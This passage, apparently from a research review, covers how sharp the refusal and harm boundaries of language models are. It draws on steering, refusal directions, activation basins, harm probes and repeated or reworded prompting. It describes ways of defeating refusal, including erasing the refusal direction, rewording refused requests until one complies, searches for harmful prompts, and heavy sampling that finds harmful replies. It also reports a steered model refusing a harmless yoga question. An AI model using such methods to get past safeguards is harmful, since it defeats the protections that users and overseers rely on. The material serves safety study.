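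Here x and y are the parts of the step along the two directions, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances at which each direction alone ends the plateau. If p is 2, the curve is an ellipse, and after each direction is scaled by its sensitivity, mixtures end the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions. If p is above 2, mixtures have to go further. An ellipse isn't enough for error correction in superposition, because it can't favor more directions than the space has dimensions.

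| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Median p |
|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts | 2.30 |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen to change later activations most | 2.16 |
| Differences between randomly paired prompts | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.02 |
| Directions of greatest variation among activations | 1.97 |

The matched-prompt result held in five other models and with several ways of measuring the output, but the effect is small. According to the formula, an even mixture has to move 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, which is about 5% further when p is 2.3. If each feature had a completely independent threshold, the mixture would have to move 41% further.

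Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true p is higher, because their estimated directions only roughly match the model's features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, and tilting the test directions moderately away from the features lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6. They also caution that a high p doesn't prove a direction is a feature. When they searched for directions with the highest p, they found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

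### Layers that cancel each other

Researchers can see some correction between layers without changing any activation. Each layer adds a vector to the activation it receives. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that in five of seven model families, this vector points partly against the one the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two vectors have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. In OLMo 7B, this pattern was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

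To check that the later layer responds to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's vector up and down. The larger the vector, the more strongly the later layer opposed it. They also computed the later layer's slopes in every direction. In some of the directions where the earlier layer had contributed most, a change of δ made the later layer add about −δ, which cancels the change. In others, the later layer added about half of δ, which reinforces it. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

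Plateaus and cancellation between neighboring layers don't always occur together. GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus without this cancellation, while Janiak and colleagues did not see plateaus in Gemma, which has it. A plateau with a sharp edge also needs cancellation that works for small changes and fails for larger ones. If a layer cancels a fixed share of every change, it shrinks the whole curve equally, so a straight line stays straight.

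### Saturation and other explanations

Saturation could produce plateaus even if there were no errors to correct. For example, the softmax in attention gives a token a weight close to 0 when its score is far below the others and close to 1 when its score is far above them, so changing the score further at either extreme has almost no effect. Shinkle and Heimersheim considered this explanation, but the plateaus remained when they froze attention. That experiment doesn't rule out saturation in neurons, such as a GeLU neuron whose output stays near zero when its input is very negative.

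Saturation alone doesn't explain why real activations sit on plateaus when artificial ones with similar statistics do not. Training might put them there because that makes predictions more robust. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention that real activations may lie on a lower-dimensional surface, with later layers moving stray activations back onto it. These explanations are compatible, and saturating neurons could be how a model corrects errors. There is good evidence that MLP blocks damp small changes around real activations, but only weak evidence so far that they do so because of superposition.

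### Interpolated activations and real prompts

No text lies halfway between "very" and "in", and perhaps no prompt produces the activations between A and B. Activations on a straight path can also have unusual lengths. For example, if A and B are equally long and at right angles, the midpoint is 29% shorter than either. Shinkle and Heimersheim avoided this length problem by moving along an arc, and still found plateaus.

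But an activation with the right length can still be unnatural. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. Finlayson and colleagues found that the barriers between pairs of natural activations were mostly missing between artificial ones. Artificial activations also behaved more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. So an interpolation curve may partly reflect how a model handles unfamiliar activations, rather than where the boundary between real prompts lies.

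Points between token embeddings can still be meaningful. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes models that received a blend of the embeddings for "cats" and "dogs". The models treated the blend as an animal, and whether they treated it as one that meows depended on the proportions. A gradient-guided search through embedding space can visit such points, so boundaries there matter for that method even if no user could reach them by typing.

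The experiments also measure output distance rather than harm. In the house example, the model's top prediction is "quiet" on one side of the border and "a" on the other, and both are harmless. The distance also describes the output at only one token position, while harm usually depends on the whole reply. If a first word that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer are almost equally likely, a small change in output could matter a great deal by switching which one the model favors. The refusal and compliance basins that Finlayson and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B Instruct are closer to the boundary that matters for oversight.

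## Experiments on refusal and harm inside the model

The refusal and compliance basins lie along a direction in activation space that earlier work had linked to refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran each of 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other.

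Adding the resulting vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Erasing the vector's direction from the activations made the models stop refusing many harmful requests. A single direction was therefore enough to trigger refusal in these models, and refusal largely depended on it.

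The experiment provides little evidence about how sharp the boundary is, because Arditi and colleagues added the vector at only one fixed length. They observed the model's behavior without the vector and at that length, but not at lengths in between.

### Many directions lead to refusal

Later studies found that the refusal direction is not unique. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions worked poorly.

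Perpendicular directions can still affect each other because later layers mix them, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for pairs where erasing one direction leaves the other equally strong at every layer. They found several such directions, and in Gemma 2 2B the effects of erasing them added up, which suggests that more than one mechanism produces refusal. But they optimized all the directions for the same target replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they look.

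Models also refuse for reasons other than safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Any two directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and benign prompts. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that separate directions for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals change the reason a model gives.

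Geometry can explain how such different directions have the same effect. If the refusal boundary is locally flat and lies at a distance m from an activation, a step perpendicular to the boundary reaches it after a distance m. A step whose direction has a cosine of c with the perpendicular reaches it after m/c, so with a cosine of 0.5 the step has to be twice as long. Many directions can therefore trigger refusal even if there is only one boundary.

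Erasing a direction is a stricter test. When Joad and colleagues erased the safety direction, safety refusals mostly disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of prompts in the non-safety categories from one dataset. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in two small models. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and several different directions worked about equally well. But even five dimensions were not enough to control refusals that came from an instruction to decline every request.

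When a model reasons in writing before it answers, its behavior depends on that reasoning as well as on its activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that the written reasoning partly counteracts a change to the activations unless the model can rewrite that reasoning. A boundary measured at one layer and token may therefore move as the model writes.

These directions need not match the gradient at any particular activation, because a difference between averages describes two groups of prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to find their directions, and adding those directions triggered refusal more effectively than adding the difference between averages. They computed the gradients after a full-length step and used the log-probability of a written refusal. Both choices probably helped the search avoid plateaus.

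### How quickly refusal rises along a direction

Varying the length of the step reveals more about the boundary's shape. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) measured how often a concept appeared in models' output as more of that concept's direction was added. Most of the curves were smooth and S-shaped, like the logistic curve.

Refusal also rises gradually. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes a defense that trains a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. One experiment took the average difference between the activations of Qwen3-8B with and without this training, and added it to the untrained model's activations at different strengths. The untrained model refused more jailbreaks as the strength increased, and nearly all of them at a strength of 10. It rarely refused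 benign prompts at moderate strengths, but refused about 21% of them at the highest.

Gradual curves like these can hide sharp boundaries because they average over many prompts. Suppose each prompt flips from an answer to a refusal at one exact strength, and these strengths are spread evenly between 2 and 8. The refusal rate then rises in a straight line from 0% to 100%, even though each prompt flips abruptly. Measuring sharpness requires following one activation at a time.

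### Circles through activation space

Finlayson and colleagues did this in October 2026, using four models with about 8 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They moved activations around circles centered on the origin, which keeps the length of the activation constant. If x is an activation and u is a perpendicular direction of length 1, the circle is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ · (cos θ · x/‖x‖ + sin θ · u)

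At θ = 0, γ(θ) is the original activation, and at 180° it is the exact opposite. They passed the circle through a block of layers, f, which turns it into another closed curve, η(θ) = f(γ(θ)). The speed of that curve, ‖dη/dθ‖, measures how far the output moves for a small change in angle. By the chain rule, it equals the size of the block's slope along the circle times the circle's radius.

At high speed, the layers push nearby activations apart, which Finlayson and colleagues call expansion, and at low speed they squeeze them together. Finlayson and colleagues also used spheres, on which expansion is the factor by which a tiny patch of surface grows. In these maps, a plateau appears as a basin of low expansion and a steep transition as a barrier of high expansion.

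Around a single natural activation, the speed was low near the activation and peaked about 90° away on each side. Circles through two activations were more informative because they showed the barriers that separate natural activations. These barriers are mostly missing between artificial activations, even those with the same mean and covariance as natural ones.

Finlayson and colleagues took 128 new pairs of natural activations and scored each pair by the height of its barrier, giving zero to pairs that shared a basin. They compared natural and artificial pairs using AUROC, the probability that a random pair from one group scores higher than a random pair from the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC was between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation.

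These figures concern natural and artificial activations, and say nothing about how well barriers separate refusal from compliance.

### The refusal and compliance basins

Finlayson and colleagues computed a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct using the method of Arditi and colleagues. They then drew an expansion map around the activation at each token of a reply, with the refusal direction as one axis and a random direction as the other.

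When the model answered the benign request, "Why is the sky blue?", each activation sat in a basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. The harmful request asked how to poison someone, and the model refused. In many of the maps for this refusal, the activation sat in a deep basin on the refusal side, and there was a shallow basin on the compliance side.

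Finlayson and colleagues then returned to the question about the sky and moved only the activation at the first token of the reply to the point of lowest speed in the refusal basin. The model refused to answer. Later activations also tended to fall in the refusal basin, even though the researchers didn't alter them. Earlier experiments had usually applied a weaker push at every token.

The last result also has an ordinary explanation. A single push may be enough because, once a reply begins like a refusal, those first words make further refusal likely.

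The refusal evidence consists of a few illustrated cases. Finlayson and colleagues don't report a success rate over many prompts or the refusal probability at points along the path. The maps show where the layers stretch activation space, but not whether the model begins to refuse before, at or after the top of the barrier. Readers therefore can't calculate a width for the refusal boundary, like the 10%-to-90% distance on a logistic curve.

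### A larger test with languages

Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger causal test on the language a model writes in, which is easy to check automatically because English, Greek and Chinese use different scripts. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 16 activations over Wikipedia articles in each language. The difference between the English and Chinese averages was a vector that often made the model continue English text with a Chinese character.

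Expansion maps along the language directions showed one basin for each language, and the English basin was the largest. Finlayson and colleagues also recorded the most likely next token at points along the path from English to Chinese. Points in the English basin mostly gave English tokens, and points in the Chinese basin gave Chinese ones. This result links the basins directly to the model's output, a link the refusal maps don't provide.

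If crossing into the right basin is what matters, a step of fixed length should sometimes stop short of it or go past it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore adjusted the step for each activation so that it ended at the lowest-speed point of the neighboring basin. They compared this with fixed steps on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the most likely next token was Chinese, or was clearly from another script:

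| Length of the step | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other pages | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Best fixed length on tuning data | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Adjusted to reach the basin | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Chosen for each token with knowledge of the output | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, didn't belong to any one language. On the other web pages, aiming for the basin reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese tokens by 4%, compared with the tuned fixed length. On Wikipedia, where the tuning data came from, the changes were only about 6% and 2%.

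The basins therefore predict something about the output without tuning on labeled outputs. But the gain over a well-chosen fixed step is small, and the last row shows that the lowest-speed point is often not the best place to stop. The comparison also doesn't include a rule that adjusts the step for each activation without using basins, so part of the gain could come from the adjustment alone.

### Activation probes and matched requests

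A model can have separate basins for refusal and compliance without having separate regions for harmful and harmless requests. Researchers often test for separate regions with a probe, a simple classifier that computes a harm score from activations. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models on 100 openly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. Each probe's direction was again the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of a second set of harmful requests would score above it.

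The probes' AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on new requests of the same broad kind. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 matched pairs that shared a topic and had similar wording. For example, a request to analyze a malicious program for an authorized investigation shares much of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for unauthorized use. The AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on these pairs.

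The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model. But ranking pairs correctly doesn't guarantee that a single threshold can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.8 and 0.7 in one pair, and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 0.5 also blocks the harmless one at 0.7.

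Other kinds of probe made different mistakes on the same 70 pairs:

| Probe | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Three other classifiers trained on the same broad data | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two probes that allow for normal variation in activations, fitted on 3,008 requests | 87–97% | 13–26% |

Even with new thresholds chosen from the matched pairs, the first type of probe still misclassified 23% to 33% of held-out requests. New classifiers trained on matched pairs did much better, with an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs in the three models tested. So the activations contain information that separates the two groups, and much of the overlap comes from the direction that the first probes used.

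Some of that information may be superficial. A language model wrote the pairs, and a classifier trained only on their word frequencies also reached an AUROC of 0.955. Other developers had modified the refusal behavior of two of the five models, although clear and mixed results occurred in both the modified and unmodified groups. Schwarz labeled all the pairs alone, but an automated judge matched 94% of the labels across a larger collection.

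Such a linear probe has the same gradient everywhere, so it has no plateaus and there is always a clear direction toward a higher score. This is a problem for oversight because a higher score often means a more dangerous topic rather than a more harmful request.

### A proposed closed boundary around harmful requests

An older study, *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024), also found overlap but drew the boundary differently. The researchers collected activations from Vicuna-7B for more than 30,000 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts, then projected the activations onto two dimensions. In most layers, they saw no clear straight line between benign and harmful prompts. The same groups had looked easy to separate in samples of about 100 prompts per type.

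Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks mostly lay outside it. Gao and colleagues therefore proposed a closed safety boundary around the cluster. To look for this boundary, they moved the activations of harmful prompts in random directions and recorded how often the model's defenses held. The rate started above 99% and fell most steeply over one range of distances, which was 10 to 20 at the first layer.

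That drop is not very sharp in relative width, because the range is as wide as the distance before it. It is also an average over many prompts. Large random changes can damage a model's understanding of the text, so a lost refusal may partly reflect confusion instead of a boundary between safe and unsafe requests. The lack of a straight dividing line is also uncertain, because groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may still be separable in the original 4,096 dimensions.

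Gao and colleagues developed a defense from this idea. It pulls unusually large or small entries of an activation back toward their average and leaves ordinary entries almost unchanged. In their tests, it blocked more than 98% of jailbreaks on average and lowered general performance by less than 2%.

### Harm that develops over a reply

A probe that reads only the request also can't predict what the model will do with it. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labeled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning traces, the text that models write before answering. Some models gradually argued themselves out of a refusal, while others switched abruptly to harmful planning. About 69% of the sentences were harmful, 23% were neutral and 9% were steps toward safety.

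A sentence's label can depend on what comes after it. A warning that an activity is illegal counts as caution if a refusal follows, and as an empty disclaimer if harmful instructions follow. Both probes and language-model judges were much less accurate at distinguishing finer types of behavior, though further training helped. A single activation may therefore not contain enough information to determine which side of a harm boundary a sentence falls on.

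### How a sharp decision can come from a blurred signal

Refusal is a model behavior, while harm depends partly on facts outside the model, such as whether a user has permission. The two are also distinct inside the model, where Zhao and colleagues found a separate direction for each. Adding the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and proposes coupling them as a defense.

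Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which information the refusal decision uses. In four models, the activation at the position just before the reply varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, compared with more than 30 at positions in the request. The decision to refuse therefore relies on fairly few dimensions.

In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations within 42 pairs of matched requests, covering progressively more of the dimensions that represent moral content. Swapping 16 dimensions reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgments but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal, so the extra moral detail seemed to add nothing to that effect.

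This is evidence that OLMo's refusals depend on a fairly crude cue for harm, though the sample is small and a confidence interval for one measure of the gap includes zero. The result doesn't hold for every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, comparable swaps reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of that on moral judgment. Refusal also seemed to be determined earlier in Llama. Swapping in harmful content at layer 16 increased refusal, but swapping it out had a clear effect only at earlier layers.

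A made-up example shows how a crude cue can produce a sharp boundary in the wrong place. Suppose a model reduces each request to one number, s, and its refusal probability follows the earlier logistic curve with k = 40, crossing 50% at s = 0.5. Harmless requests on a sensitive topic have a mean s of 0, and harmful ones have a mean of 1. Within each group, s is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The AUROC of s is then 0.76, within the range that Schwarz found on matched pairs.

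The refusal probability rises from 10% to 90% over a narrow range that contains only about 4% of requests. The model confidently answers or refuses nearly all the others, but about 31% of each group are on the wrong side of the boundary. A better cue would correct these mistakes, while a steeper curve would only leave fewer requests undecided.

An oversight method that follows the cue always has a direction to move in, but the cue doesn't show which requests are harmful. A method that follows the refusal probability tracks the model's actual decision, but that probability is almost flat around a typical harmless request, so the method has little slope to follow.

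## Measurements of refusal on real and reworded prompts

Researchers can also look for sharp boundaries by sending a model prompts and counting its refusals. This works even for commercial models whose activations outsiders can't see. But refusals can vary for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

Let r(x) be the probability that a model refuses prompt x. If r(x) is 0.5, the model refuses the same prompt on about half of runs and answers it on the rest. The difference |r(x) − r(x′)| measures how much the refusal probability changes between x and a close neighbor x′, such as a paraphrase. If r(x) is 0.99 and r(x′) is 0.01, the model is consistent on each prompt, almost always refusing x and almost always answering x′, but there is a boundary between them.

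If a tester sends each of two wordings once, the chance of getting one refusal and one answer is 98% when the refusal probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 50% when both are 0.5. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a boundary.

Measuring r(x) takes many samples. With n replies, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), which at r = 0.5 is 0.22 for five replies and 0.05 for a hundred. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids sampling by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed list of refusal openings. This misses refusals that begin in other ways, and it can count an ordinary answer as a refusal because "No," is on the list.

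### Asking the same prompt again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that determine which tokens the software draws). A language model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts that received more than one label:

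| Model | Temperature 0, 5 replies | Temperature 1, 5 replies | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

A prompt counts as flipping if even one of its 20 replies gets a different label from the rest. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.95 has a 64% chance of flipping, so most of the prompts that flipped may be far from an even split. Only 7% to 12% had a majority label that covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable.

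Using three labels instead of two also inflates the flip rate. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some flips come from inconsistent labeling by the judge. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies at temperature 0, but the judge labeled the replies inconsistently for nine of those prompts.

Average refusal rates barely show this instability. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), switching two Qwen models from greedy decoding to sampling lowered their refusal rates on prompts they should refuse by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

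Detecting rare failures takes far more samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful queries. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the queries under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 samples. If each reply had a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, a query would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would have the same effect, so the 74% is reliable only if the judge's false-alarm rate is very low. If the harmful replies are real, many prompts sit on a plateau where the harm probability is tiny but not zero.

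Larger commercial models also refuse some prompts on one attempt and answer them on another. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public test sets to six models in August 2026. Whenever a model refused a prompt that the test sets didn't label harmful, Jordan asked it four more times. Claude Opus 5 gave both refusals and answers to 10.1% of these prompts, GPT-5.6 sol to 1.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 15.0%.

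Those figures leave out replies on which two judges disagreed, and disagreements were most common on borderline replies. Under the loosest rule, the share was between 21.8% and 34.5% for every model. Jordan therefore advises against using the figures to rank models. Four repeats are also too few to estimate r. The models complied with the mixed prompts in 42.3% of the replies used to select those prompts, but in 23.1% of replies in a later run. A prompt that a model nearly always refuses can enter the mixed group if the model happens to comply once.

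Some refusals come from a separate classifier rather than from the model. This classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts sent to Opus 5, about as many as the 790 that the model refused in writing. The model's gradient provides no information about the classifier's boundary.

### Rewording the request

*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) seems to show that refusal is nearly all-or-nothing. Gondil sent 300 requests about ten sensitive topics to GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The requests ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each had three wordings. For each model, at most one request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. Gondil concluded that behavior clusters at the extremes, with relatively sharp transitions.

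The design makes this result almost inevitable. Three of the models gave 900 replies each, one per wording, so a request's refusal rate could normally be only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. None of these is between 40% and 60%, so even a model that refused at random half the time would leave that range empty.

The number of requests with mixed outcomes is more informative. It was 75 for GPT-5.2, between 32 and 38 for the Claude models and 18 for Llama, while a model that refused at random half the time would average 225. Refusals were much more consistent than chance, but GPT-5.2 still gave mixed results on a quarter of the requests. Each wording got only one reply, so we can't tell whether the wording or the sampling caused the mixed results. Gondil doesn't state the sampling temperature.

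In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts that looked risky, generated five paraphrases of each and tested nine models on about 10,000 prompts. They used temperature 0 to remove most of the sampling noise. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had answered, then computed a "confusion" score from differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75.

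| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost equally often but had very different confusion rates. The difference doesn't show that Mistral switches more often between refusing and answering paraphrases of the same prompt, because the rate rises as refused prompts become less similar to their answered neighbors. A high rate may only mean that the nearest answered prompts are far away. Mistral's 499 refusals could be spread over as many as 499 of the 2,000 groups of paraphrases, or concentrated in about 84 groups that it refused almost entirely. The share of groups with mixed outcomes could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 25%.

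Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, measured how often rewording a refused request gets a model to comply. The study began with 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused. Heverin reworded each one 25 times, for example by giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical, and labeled the replies by hand. GPT-4.1 still refused 94.7% of the rewordings and GPT-4o refused 95.6%. But for 31.8% of the original requests to GPT-4.1 and 27.7% of those to GPT-4o, at least one rewording got partial or full compliance.

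If GPT-4.1 had been equally likely to comply with every rewording, at 5.3%, about 74% of the requests would have flipped at least once. Fewer than half that many did, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of requests. Compliance depended heavily on what the user asked for. GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 24% of the rewordings that asked for ransomware text, such as a ransom note, but with none that asked for malware code.

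Heverin measures the instability around each request with refusal boundary entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of replies with each of the three labels. It is zero when all the replies have the same label and about 1.58 bits when the labels are equally common. A request with 24 refusals and one full answer scores 0.24 bits. The median was zero for both models, so for each model, at least half of the requests had replies that all received the same label.

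Each rewording got only one reply, so some flips may be due to sampling. Some rewordings also asked for something milder, such as a general description instead of working details, so an answer to one of them doesn't necessarily show a boundary between two versions of the same request.

Single-word edits are a cleaner test. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) took benign prompts that models had refused and replaced one content word in each with a harmless-sounding synonym. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points, so random variation between runs explains little of the effect.

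Larger changes in framing can affect refusal rates more. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports no refusals when questions about doctors and nursing homes were worded as requests for a list, but refusal rates of 64% to 84% when they were worded as requests for advice or questions about trust.

The operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message, can also affect how often a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, with five replies to each. It also tested five of the models on 36 of the prompts under four versions of the system prompt. Across these versions, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for two Claude models, but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon. Weidener and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's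 refusals depend on its whole service and not only on the model's weights. A separate filter that ignores the system prompt would explain why the Claude models' refusal rates changed so little.

### How the choice of prompts changes the result

Few prompts with middling refusal probabilities and many flips can both come from the same boundary. Suppose that 1,000 requests are spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10, and that the refusal probability at position s is

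r(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−4s))

This rises from 10% to 90% over a distance of 1.1. Each rewording moves a request by a random distance of up to 1 in either direction, and each gets one reply. The table counts a flip whenever that reply differs from the usual outcome for the original request:

| Requests tested | Refusal probability between 40% and 60% | At least one flip in 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1% | 14% |
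| The 250 between 0 and 5 | 2% | 28% |
| The 50 between 0 and 1 | 10% | 99% |

The boundary is the same in every row. A study that samples requests broadly finds almost none in the middle, while one that starts from refused requests fairly close to the boundary finds that more than a quarter flip, about as many as Heverin found. We can't measure sharpness from either number without also knowing how close the requests are to the boundary and how far each rewording moves them.

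### Maps of harmful behavior

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, tried to map the boundary directly. A language model scored prompts from 0 to 1 on how indirect they were, from a plain request to a metaphor or hypothetical story, and on how much authority the user claimed. These two scores are the axes of their maps, which they divided into 25 × 25 cells.

The search started with 100 prompts and ran for 15,000 steps. At each step, it picked a stored prompt, altered it, sent the new version to the model and had two judges score the reply in ten categories of harm. The highest category score became the new prompt's harm score. If this was higher than the score stored in the prompt's cell, the new prompt replaced the old one.

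| Model | Cells filled, out of 625 | Filled cells with a harm score above 0.5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 64.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0% | 0.47 |

Almost all the cells in Llama's map are harmful, while GPT-OSS-20B's map has harmful and safe cells interspersed. Munshi and colleagues suggest that small changes to a prompt can switch GPT-OSS-20B between harmful and safe behavior.

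But each cell shows only the worst prompt that the search found. The Llama search made an average of about 38 attempts per filled cell. If 5% of the prompts in a cell led to harmful replies, 38 independent attempts would find at least one such prompt 86% of the time. So a region of the map can look solidly harmful even if the model behaves acceptably on most prompts there.

The patchwork is also hard to interpret because prompts in neighboring cells can be about entirely different subjects. A harmful cell beside a safe one therefore doesn't mean that a small edit to a prompt switches the model between safe and harmful behavior. The results depend on the search method too. PAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites its attacks on another, filled 395 cells for GPT-OSS-20B, but only 18.5% of them were above 0.5.

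GPT-5-Mini's clean map depends on how replies were scored. Its highest score was exactly 0.50. The score seems to weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probabilities equally, in which case a reply that both judges vote safe can't score above 0.5. One search on GPT-OSS-20B also stopped at exactly 0.50, although others reached about 1. GPT-5-Mini's result may therefore mean only that the judges never both voted its replies unsafe. Since its scores averaged 0.47 and peaked at 0.50, lowering the threshold to 0.45 would put at least 40% of the filled cells above it.

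Munshi and colleagues ran shorter searches on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the searches on Sonnet filled 23% of its map and found 85 cells with scores above 0.5, with a top score of 0.98.

Two prompts with the same coordinates can have very different harm scores, so harm isn't a function of the two axes. This is a problem when the paper applies theorems about continuous harm scores to its maps.

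### What replies can't settle

As with activations, testing a finite number of points can't distinguish a jump from a steep transition. The limit is stricter for prompts, because there is no text to test between two prompts that differ by a single token.

There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between prompts. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word but ask for very different things. Measures based on sentence embeddings are meant to capture meaning, but their results depend on the encoder and the cutoff. Anonto and colleagues accepted paraphrases with a cosine similarity as low as 0.60. Gondil reports that refusal rose from 0.3% for borderline requests to 57% for likely harmful ones. These are adjacent categories on a five-level scale, with no measured distance between them.

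We can't calculate a slope from a change in refusal probability without knowing how far apart the prompts are. In the made-up example, 28% of the 250 requests still flip at least once if the smooth curve becomes a true jump at zero and rewordings can move requests by up to 1.5 instead of 1.

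## Tests of gradient attribution against exact interventions

Counting refusals shows where a model's behavior changes, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Activation patching measures each part's effect by intervening on it, and attribution patching estimates that effect from a gradient. Comparing the two on the same parts shows how well a gradient predicts the effect of an ordinary-sized change in activations.

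### The true effect and the estimate

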